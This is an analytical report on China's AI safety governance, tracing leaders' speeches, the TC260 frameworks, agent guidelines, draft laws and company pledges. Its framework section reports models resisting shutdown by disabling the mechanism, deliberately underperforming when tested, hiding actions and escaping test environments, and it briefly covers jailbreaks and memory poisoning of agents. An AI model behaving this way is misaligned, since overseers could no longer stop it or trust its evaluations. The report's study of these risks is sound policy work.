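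Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Lu argues, China needs to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to be a credible global leader. Lu points to a 2025 appeal in which more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state asked the United Nations for binding red lines. Lu leaves open whether Beijing's change is strategic or opportunistic.

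The setting of the WAIC speech supports Lu's explanation. Xi addressed foreign guests, celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. The January speech fits it less well, because the public could not read Xi's warning to the Politburo about technology going out of control until four months later. A government whose companies are close to the frontier also has more reason to fear what their models might do, so the progress of Chinese models is consistent with both concern and diplomacy.

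A third possibility is that leaders fear losing control of valuable technology. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported nine days before the speech that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. Arcesati finds it unclear whether such plans come from concern about alignment or from fear that technology and know-how will leak abroad. Fear of leaks could explain why a ministry would restrict foreign access, but it does not explain Xi's own words well, since he demanded human control of AI and encouraged open source in the same speech.

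Fear of American models is another plausible motive. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure, according to Reuters. A leader who expected attacks with such models would want monitoring, early warning and emergency response even if every Chinese model were safe.

Later rules could help distinguish these motives. If ministries restrict only foreign access to Chinese models, they are probably worried about leaks. Requiring companies to test for deception or self-replication, including in models meant only for Chinese users, would suggest that ministries are worried about the models themselves. Even real concern might not lead to a pause in development. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, a think tank on US-China relations, argued in DigiChina's 2025 forum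 that Beijing was more likely to promote general AI and look for new ways to govern it than to suppress it for fear of losing control.

### Whether experts influenced the leaders

Analysts have to infer expert influence from who briefed the Politburo, who advises the government, and which phrases recur and when. Internal memos or early drafts of speeches would be the best evidence, but none are public.

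The Politburo's briefings on AI look like the most direct evidence that scientists influenced party leaders, but their timing leaves that influence uncertain. Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in April 2025. ChinaTalk notes that both have spoken about the risks of AI, and compares them to Bengio and Hinton rather than to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. However, Gao's paper on catastrophic risk appeared three years after his lecture, and Concordia AI found no public statement by Zheng on frontier safety before July 2025, three months after his lecture. Both may already have given the same warnings in private. The leaders' interest may also have made the subject safer for them to discuss in public.

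Party staff choose the expert who gives each lecture and make sure that the content suits the leader's priorities, sometimes holding as many as three rehearsals. A professor who spoke at a session in 2013 said that the preparation took more than three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the sessions usually settle and broadcast Xi's views and rarely introduce new policy. The choice of Zheng may therefore reflect what Xi already wanted more than any new policy. Zheng works on computer vision and industrial automation, which suits Xi's emphasis on practical uses of AI, and Toner took the choice as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest kinds of model.

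Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the January 2026 lecture. About two months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Xi was therefore not simply repeating CAICT's published advice when he warned about technology going out of control, although Yu may have given different advice in the lecture.

Advisory posts show that an expert has access over a longer period. Xue Lan has lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently in 2019, on emergency management. The systems Xi called for in 2025 belong to that field. Xue could have influenced how the leaders think about disasters in general, but he gave that lecture years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of what they learned about frontier AI.

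When Xi said at WAIC that AI must always be under human control, he was repeating a phrase from his own 2023 initiative and from the 2021 norms of Xue's committee at the science ministry. Party drafters probably took the phrase from the committee or from a source both had used. The shared wording doesn't show that the drafters and the committee meant the same thing, since a phrase that officials have already approved is easy to reuse.

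Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk thought it echoed CnAISDA's proposal in Paris for early-warning thresholds, but Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in the national emergency plan as revised in February 2025. In July 2023 China's ambassador had also asked the UN Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms", in a speech that MIRI quotes. Officials had therefore used this language before CnAISDA existed, and Xi's call leaves out the thresholds, the more distinctive part of CnAISDA's proposal.

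Singer and ChinaTalk also disagree somewhat about where Xi got the phrase "public good". Singer wrote that he took it directly from international statements such as the one scientists signed in Venice. ChinaTalk finds some influence plausible but points out that Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, not to AI safety. Xi also said "international" where the scientists had written "global", a difference that Xinhua's English report obscured.

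The April 2025 session took place ten weeks after CnAISDA launched in Paris, and Singer thought that Xi's statement made the network more credible. ChinaTalk suggests that staff may have begun preparing the session in January, in response to DeepSeek's new models. If so, the launch did not prompt the session, though it could still have affected what Xi said at it.

Experts' ideas may also have reached Xi through the regulators. Twenty-two months before Xi's speech at WAIC, TC260 warned in its 2024 framework that AI might one day compete with humans for control. Party drafters could have taken the idea from this document, which the regulators had approved, without consulting the scientists who first argued for it.

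Stronger evidence would be a decision that experts had asked for and that had a real downside for China, such as a rule that companies must stop developing a model once it reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Xi has not publicly called for such a limit, or for companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which Yao and Xue urged in 2023.

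## How frontier risks entered the national standards committee's frameworks

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In each version it lists the dangers of AI, recommends remedies and advises developers, service providers and users. Companies don't have to follow the advice, but TC260 also drafts national standards for AI, so a danger on its list is more likely to become something companies must test for.

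The table tracks four frontier concerns across versions 1.0 (2024), 2.0 (September 2025) and 3.0 (2026) of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

| Concern | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possibility "in the future", last on the list of risks | Human control comes first among the principles for trustworthy AI | Reported behaviour of existing models, such as refusing to shut down |
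| Mass-casualty weapons | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists could obtain the knowledge through models that look up documents | Prompt action on threats to human survival; research on shared rules for catastrophic risks |
| Open models | Flaws spread when developers build on a flawed model | Criminals could also train "malicious models" more easily | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
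| Agents | No separate entry | No separate category | Four groups of risks and an appendix |

TC260's 2024 framework divided risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from how people use it. In 2025, TC260 also added derivative risks, which are the wider effects of AI on society, for example on jobs and ethics. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* incorrectly attributes this third category to the 2024 version.

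Version 3.0 keeps all three categories of risk. Inherent risks concern models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks include those from agents, robots and cyberattacks that use AI. Derivative risks include damage to the environment and culture, as well as AI escaping human control. This last category appears as "secondary" in one heading of the English table of contents and "derivative" in another. The official English version of Xi's WAIC speech also uses "secondary".

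### Loss of control, from distant scenario to reported fault

In 2024 TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". It listed this under ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. The category mattered because TC260 recommended remedies for each group of risks. For ethical risks, it recommended that developers check training data and outputs for discrimination, and give AI systems in important sectors effective emergency controls. Only the emergency controls could help against a system escaping human control. In autumn 2024, AI Safety in China noted that the technical measures largely did not target frontier risks.

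Version 2.0 made human control a principle for designing AI systems. Sheehan and Singer quote the provision that people "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, so that an operator could stop a system at once. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that this version had brought existential risks into policy.

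In 2026, TC260 acknowledged that some AI models might interfere with attempts to stop them. In a boxed note in version 3.0, it cites industry reports that certain models kept working after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown mechanism. According to the note, other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid their actions, to get a more favourable result. TC260 also mentions models that broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems to raise their scores.

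TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control or interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. It does not name the models or the reports. The refusals to shut down resemble those in Palisade Research's staged experiments with OpenAI's o3, which CAICT had cited in January.

TC260 now classes this behaviour as an inherent risk of AI models, alongside false statements and weak safeguards. Engineers can look for it before release, as they would for any other defect. In 2024, TC260 had described it as a future event, so nobody could have tested a model for it. Version 3.0 also has a principle that 1.0 lacked, on trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control". TC260 singles out agents whose behaviour becomes uncontrolled and asks that AI always remain under human control, as Xi had asked at WAIC two months earlier.

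In the preface to 3.0, TC260 still warns of the more distant danger. It writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through repeated self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology's pace and direction will go beyond what they can predict and control. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured to the Politburo, gave much the same warning at WAIC in 2025.

### Weapons of mass destruction

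TC260 addressed weapons directly from the start, writing in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data and that providers get better at tracing what customers use AI systems for. The criticism that its measures did not target frontier risks is therefore less fair for weapons than for loss of control.

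A year later TC260 described one route to the danger more precisely, warning that extremists and terrorists might get weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it prepares an answer. Sheehan and Singer count the exclusion of sensitive training data among the remedies in 2.0, but TC260 had recommended it in almost the same words in 2024. It is also a poor remedy for this route, because a model can look up a document that was never in its training data.

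Counting mentions of "loss of control" would be misleading because TC260 used the phrase for two different risks in version 2.0. One is that AI systems escape human direction. The other is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, which could happen when an AI system is following its user's instructions, for example if the user is a terrorist.

In 2026, Version 3.0 added risks to human survival and development to the list of harms that call for prompt action. The 2024 list consisted of threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. TC260 now also wants research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Four days before TC260 published Version 3.0, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

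State bodies do not necessarily test for the risks that TC260 lists. CAICT left chemical, biological and nuclear risks out of its November 2025 report, fourteen months after TC260 had listed them. In February 2026, CAICT added misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark plan, but AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test for the new risks systematically.

### Open and closed models

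In 2024, TC260 treated open source more as a remedy than a risk. It warned that a flaw in one model could pass to others built on it, but it also recommended sharing AI technology under open-source terms to make China's supply chain more secure. Version 2.0 of its framework added the risk that criminals could retrain an open model for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer call this version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, though they find its remedy unsatisfying. TC260 asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread, which would not stop anyone from retraining a model that had no flaws.

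In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 says the two main problems with open models are that users can remove, weaken or get round the safeguards and that the developer cannot update every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone and keep the rules opaque, outsiders have trouble auditing the safeguards, and users cannot adjust them. It also says these safeguards are poor at judging context.

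Western researchers also complain that they cannot properly audit closed models. But the weaknesses of closed models are easier to correct, because a developer can repair a safeguard for all customers at once or give auditors access later, while nobody can recall published weights. By presenting the criticisms of open and closed models together, TC260 can admit the risks of open models without suggesting that China's developers should close theirs. Chinese experts are still debating whether they should.

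TC260 also set limits on how people may use open models. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television transcript, the interviewer says that version 3.0 prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using them, and calls these prohibitions "red lines". The scientists in Beijing had used the term for things no AI system should do, while the interviewer uses it for limits on people's conduct. A criminal who has already downloaded a model has little reason to obey these prohibitions.

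In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration of China's data and technology centre admits that testing is behind. He says China urgently needs regular expert tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

### Agents and Appendix 2

Agents became a public concern in China in early 2026, when people rushed to install OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model operate a computer. In February the industry ministry warned about some versions of OpenClaw through its vulnerability database. The national computer emergency response centre and the Ministry of State Security issued their own warnings in March. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the software safely. In May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)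 and two economic ministries issued joint opinions on agents, which the CAC explains in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

That September TC260 gave agents their own place among the application risks, in four groups. A company that lets an agent order its office supplies could run into all of them:

- **Identity and permissions:** the agent may make any payment, so a thief who steals its password can empty the account.
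- **Reasoning and planning:** the company asks the agent to keep the printers running, and it buys a hundred new printers.
- **Use of tools:** someone has tampered with the agent's price-comparison service, which now sends it to a fraudulent seller.
- **Memory:** an attacker plants a false note in the agent's records, and the agent trusts the same seller again next month.

Appendix 2 is a framework for managing the risks of agents. It takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices together.

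All four examples are ordinary security problems that a company could handle by limiting payments and keeping good records. TC260's section on cyberattacks is closer to frontier risks. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack another system to finish the job. According to a second boxed note, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, got past the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks. Only seven months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory had published results in which the best agents broke into one machine but could not reach the next.

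TC260 also treats AI-controlled robots and other machines as a separate source of risk, because a false perception or a bad decision can injure someone. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that these additions reflect a structural change. Wen argues that the internet mostly carried information from the real world into a virtual one, whereas agents can now turn a virtual action into a physical effect.

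### Grading an AI system

Appendix 1 of version 3.0 sets out principles for grading risks by three factors: where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. TC260 wants safety measures to match the grade and expects regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme. Sheehan and Singer, who found the same three factors in version 2.0, call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

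For example, suppose a provincial power company has an agent that balances electricity supply and can disconnect parts of the grid. The setting is critical infrastructure, where a mistake could cut power to a hospital. The agent's level of intelligence is high, since it plans many steps ahead and carries them out without asking. Its scale is large, because millions of people depend on the grid. The agent should therefore receive one of the highest grades.

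The same company might use the same model in a chatbot that answers questions about bills. This chatbot would affect a similar number of people, but it should receive a much lower grade because a wrong answer would cost a customer only a little money and the chatbot cannot control the grid. The power company might also lower the agent's grade by having an engineer approve each disconnection, if the regulator counts independence as part of intelligence.

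A high grade should lead to closer checking. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, told state television that the company should assess itself, a third party should verify the result, and the regulator should review some cases or make spot checks. Li also wants testers to change the content and scope of their tests as the technology develops.

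This method suits a regulator supervising thousands of different products. Like the Shanghai framework, it considers the setting and the model's abilities. TC260 adds the number of people affected but has no separate factor for who might cause the harm, so it gives a regulator less help in telling careless users from malicious ones.

The larger weakness concerns models that only their developers use so far. Even a very powerful one has few users and no sensitive application, so two of the three factors would lower its grade. Yet according to TC260's own note, the models that broke out of their test environments did so during testing. TC260 had a more suitable idea in 2024, when it proposed registering AI systems once their computing power and reasoning ability reached a certain threshold, though it did not say what the threshold should be. Scientists at the Beijing dialogue had asked for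 something similar six months earlier.

### Export controls as a safety risk

In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 gives equal weight to development and security and, in the same sentence, makes the innovative development of AI the "first task" (第一要务). It gave development the same priority in 2024. TC260 also encourages regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision, with more room for mistakes. A developer could use this language to argue against almost any costly test.

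The most obvious adaptation to state priorities is an entry on the supply chain. TC260 lists among the *inherent* risks of AI that certain countries use export controls and technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. An English reader who expects a list of safety risks will find this entry out of place, because a foreign government's trade policy is not a flaw in AI technology. The entry makes sense only because anquan includes security of supply, so a hospital losing its AI system to an American sanction counts as a risk, as it would if the cause were a software fault.

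TC260 did not object to export controls in general. In its 2024 framework, it told Chinese developers who supplied models abroad to comply with export control requirements. In September 2026, TC260 again listed foreign controls as a risk. The next month, Concordia AI explained to its readers China's own new export controls on AI.

Political control of information also affects how TC260 describes technical problems. In 3.0, it explains how attackers trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and the harm it mentions is illegal information. It also warns that unsuitable training data can spoil the alignment of a model's values and lead to illegal output. Western researchers worry about the same attacks and also use the word "alignment", but they are more likely to be thinking of weapon recipes than forbidden political statements. A company that strengthens its safeguards to satisfy the censors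 might also make its models better at refusing requests for weapons, but only if it tests for both.

The emphasis has shifted somewhat, however. In 2024, TC260's general principles included protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The corresponding paragraph in version 3.0 replaces this phrase with the call for shared rules on catastrophic risks, although national security still appears elsewhere in the text.

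### How researchers joined the drafting

Researchers and companies contributed to the frameworks under the CAC's guidance. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Frontier safety researchers gained a more permanent place in TC260 on 20 March 2026, when the committee announced its working group on AI safety, WG9. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled most AI safety standards alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who studies frontier risk. One of the four vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, whom Zeng Yi's Beijing institute named as its deputy director in 2024. The other three, Zhang Zhen, Sheng Xiaobao and Hou Yuanwei, come from bodies that deal with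 cybersecurity or policing, so security specialists hold most of the senior posts.

On 4 April TC260 published its priorities for 2026: grading the security of AI applications, assessing the maturity of safety capabilities, AI companions and similar services, agents, technical safeguards, and protecting data and personal information. Zhou had asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but none of these headings mentions biological weapons or loss of control. A standard on agents or safeguards could still cover both.

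The second priority is closely related to the Safety Capability Maturity Model that Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented at CnAISDA's workshop in July. A maturity model usually rates an organisation rather than a product. Staff at a low-rated developer might test a model only when someone remembers to, while those at a high-rated one would follow a written procedure, record the results and improve the procedure after each failure. Such a rating can show whether a developer is likely to notice a dangerous ability, but a well-organised company can still build a dangerous model. Zhou runs the laboratory and chairs the working group, so the laboratory's maturity model has a clear path into a national standard, although TC260 may choose a different one.

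In the spring of 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China summarises in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260 divides what an agent does into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with remedies for each. Most are near-term problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also recommends limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control.

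The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. A basic security framework comes first on the list, which also includes standards for testing agents, connecting them safely and managing several agents that work together. TC260 has also admitted Concordia AI to the working group, so an organisation that specialises in frontier risk can now help write the standards. This also means that Concordia AI belongs to a body that its own newsletter covers.

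### Legal force

| Document or body | Purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | List risks and recommend remedies | None; technical guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark |
| Working group WG9 | Drafts AI safety standards | No power over companies; a standard binds them only if it is mandatory or a rule requires it |
| Safety Capability Maturity Model | Rates how well an organisation manages safety | None unless a standard or regulator adopts it |
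| Agent report (2026) | Describes threats and proposes standards | None; research for future standards |
| Emergency response guide (2025) | Helps organisations classify, grade and handle AI incidents | None; voluntary practice guidance |

Guidance can still influence companies. On state television, the scholar Wen predicted that regulators will measure companies against 3.0 and that companies which follow it will win their customers' trust. Hearing this on state television may make companies feel less free to ignore the guidance.

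TC260 has also acted quickly on some of its own recommendations. In 2024 it called for labels on AI-generated content and for emergency plans and drills. Within about a year, labelling standards were in force and TC260 had published its emergency response guide (on 22 September 2025). But TC260 has so far included frontier risks more readily in its frameworks than in the more practical documents that follow them. AI Safety in China found that the emergency response guide did not explicitly address frontier risks, and TC260 had left deception and self-improvement out of a draft national standard after mentioning them in earlier guidance.

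One reason may be that officials are still undecided. A guest who discusses version 2.0 on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks the government is considering AI safety but has not made up its mind. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding laws and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. Guidance suits an undecided regulator because TC260 can revise its view of a risk every September without changing what the law requires of ministries or companies.

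## What binds Chinese developers, and what they have promised

TC260's frameworks are only guidance, so Chinese developers' legal duties come from elsewhere. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. In early December 2026, none of the main binding rules required developers to test models for catastrophic risk. Some companies had promised to run such tests, but there was little public evidence that they had done so.

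### The generative AI measures of 2023

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any public chatbot.

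Under TC260's technical guidance of February 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable for it to pass the assessment. The questions cover topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can help make a biological weapon.

The CAC's draft was even stricter about content, requiring all training data to reflect "core socialist values", The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports. This would have delayed new models by months, because early Chinese models were trained partly on foreign websites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain material that China censors.

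The measures also leave out much of what happens before a public launch. According to AI Safety in China, a group of legal and industry experts, including the law professor Zhang Linghan, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that Chinese regulators concentrate on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. They thought this helped innovation. It also means a company can train a very dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything.

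### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics reviews

In October 2025 China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, provide data and computing power, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and gives developers no new duties. A ministry could still cite it when proposing compulsory tests.

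A rule on research ethics applies more directly to model development. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. The committees review projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a further expert review. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China reports that the ministry removed this exception.

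An ethics committee could ask for a dangerous-capability test before a company trains a model. Whether committees will do so depends largely on supporting standards that CAICT and another institute have yet to write. A company's own committee may also hesitate to stop the company's most important project.

The CAC writes more exact rules for harms that people already experience. Its regulation on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14.

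### The guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint opinions on AI agents. A CAC official said that agents' independence and broad permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". The opinions set a direction for regulators and companies but contain no penalties of their own.

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the text in full. The three agencies want companies to separate decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. An office agent might sort emails by itself, ask before paying an invoice, and leave contracts for its user to sign. The agencies say users should always know what an agent has decided and have the final say.

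The agencies also want stricter control in sensitive sectors and key industries. The CAC and the regulator for each sector should decide where companies may use agents there, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Tests could become compulsory, for example, for an agent that approves loans or helps run a hospital. For everyday entertainment and office work, companies can mostly assess themselves. Because the duty to test would depend on how people use the agent, it would not oblige a developer to find out whether the underlying model has catastrophic abilities.

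The agencies were at least as interested in promoting AI agents as in restraining them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines identify 19 typical uses, from scientific research to social governance. The State Council had already set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for agents and similar products by 2027.

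According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American warnings about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. In their view, people can always limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This argument works well for agents that do routine tasks, such as ordering office supplies, but is weaker for models that can get round such limits, like those TC260 described four months later.

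In November 2026 the industry ministry began to regulate devices that contain agents, with a notice on their access to telecommunications networks. 中金在线's *划界立规引导AI健康发展* (2026), a commentary on a financial news site, explains that the notice covers the AI inside a device as well as the hardware. This lets the ministry check a product before it goes on sale, but the check does not apply to models that companies offer online or use internally.

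### The scholars' draft laws

In 2023 the State Council announced plans for a comprehensive AI law. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and in March 2025 its standing committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation. The State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

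Legal scholars have written their own drafts in the meantime. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law each led a group. In April 2026 a third group, at Nanjing University, proposed a 13-page "basic law", less than half the length of the earlier two drafts.

The Nanjing scholars' draft would ban uses of AI that support terrorism or harm national security. It would class an activity as high-risk if, for example, it affects people's lives or critical infrastructure, or if the AI system could cause systemic risk by spreading content or making automated decisions on a large scale. This could cover some frontier models, but the draft leaves the details to later regulations. Even if the legislature passed it, a regulator would still have to decide which dangerous abilities developers must test for.

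Zhou has gone further in an essay published separately from the Academy's draft. He cites scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Concordia AI reports that Zhou wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. Officials would need good evidence that a model met those conditions, and developers currently have no duty to provide that evidence.

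Zhou and Zhang co-wrote the *Science* article with a group that included Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They warned of "extreme risks" if people misuse open models, suggested more caution with frontier models, and urged Chinese developers to be more "transparent and evidence-based" about safety. Employees of two large developers therefore publicly supported better disclosure, but this did not commit their companies to it.

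Chinese experts disagree about whether the country needs a single AI law. Two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that it was too early for one, because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Zhou wants one urgently but admits that lawyers have not reached a consensus. Zhang sees the slower pace of legislation as a change of method. In essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she suggests adding AI provisions to other laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, as legislators revise them. This is easier for cars, which already have a law and a regulator, than for a general-purpose model that might help with both a cyberattack and a biological weapon, because no existing law covers all of the model's dangers.

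### The Seoul and AIIA pledges

Chinese developers have made two main sets of safety promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu (Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with leading Western companies. The start-ups 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of AIIA, CAICT's industry alliance. Concordia AI names eight of the 17: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek.

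| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, in which testers attack a model, and other tests | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Test safety and security rigorously, for example by red teaming |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | None in Concordia AI's summary |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |
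| Safety staff | Assign responsibility and resources | Give resources to a dedicated safety team |
| Response to an intolerable risk | Do not develop or release the model if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | None in Concordia AI's summary |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None |

The AIIA signatories also promised to protect data and infrastructure, and to study the safety of agents and robots. These commitments are useful, but a company could keep its promise on red teaming by testing only for forbidden content. Seoul signatories, by contrast, have to look for severe risks and decide in advance which results would stop a release.

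AIIA's pledge had a more definite follow-up within China. CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Any company that reported gave CAICT, a ministry's think tank, some view of its work, but outsiders cannot use the reports unless CAICT or the companies publish them.

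CAICT revised the pledge in July 2025 and put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The company may have objected to the new text or simply not taken part, so its absence is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about safety.

Later pledges have focused on agents. Thirteen companies signed agent safety commitments through AIIA, according to AI Safety in China. In November 2026, CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and 14 other organisations launched a convention on agents at the World Internet Conference. *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (Cui, 2026) describes eight measures, many of which help agents from different companies work together. The organisations also promised to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run and build automatic circuit breakers. They name loss of control over an agent's behaviour as a danger,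 but their promises are a form of self-discipline.

### Frameworks that companies have not published

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to check. As AI Frontiers noted, no Chinese signatory had kept its commitments by October 2025, eight months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework as of 3 June 2026. Of the three, only Z.ai had signed at Seoul and therefore broken a promise.

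To satisfy the Seoul commitments, Z.ai would need a framework explaining what it will itself test for and which results would make it withhold a model. The open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework, which Z.ai helped write, is not a substitute for one.

The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus overall and DeepSeek an F. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral AI also failed, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C-plus. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

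These grades partly measure how much a company discloses. The experts relied on public documents and a survey, which Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer. A developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a low grade. The panel included Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, who signed the scientists' red lines, so their views on what companies should do were already well known.

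The experts credited Z.ai with having ways to respond to incidents and reduce threats from its internal use of AI. They found Alibaba Cloud more open than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to act against their instructions or intended goals. But they criticised all three companies for leaving safety to the government, which one expert called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Relying on the government is especially risky when its rules do not require tests for catastrophic risk.

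Western companies have had more legal reason to publish frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that several American developers expanded theirs as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Publishing a framework lets outsiders notice when a company weakens or drops a promise, but doesn't prevent the company from doing so.

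### New departments and cyber safeguards

ByteDance has made the clearest organisational change. On 13 October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness. Zheng Jiayi, in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, reports that the department is responsible for safety tests, alignment training, safeguards and risk monitoring, and that its goals include preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 2023 measures do not cover these risks.

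The department took over Seed's Responsible AI team and some staff from a chat team, so it is not entirely new. But Seed also began recruiting ten more researchers and promised the department computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams receive, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). That promise matters because testing and retraining large models takes a lot of computing power. Seed said it would seek independent testing too.

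ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department can delay a release or demand more tests. If it can only advise, managers could launch a model despite a bad result. The department differs from the company-wide AI data and safety department that ByteDance reportedly formed in August (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026).

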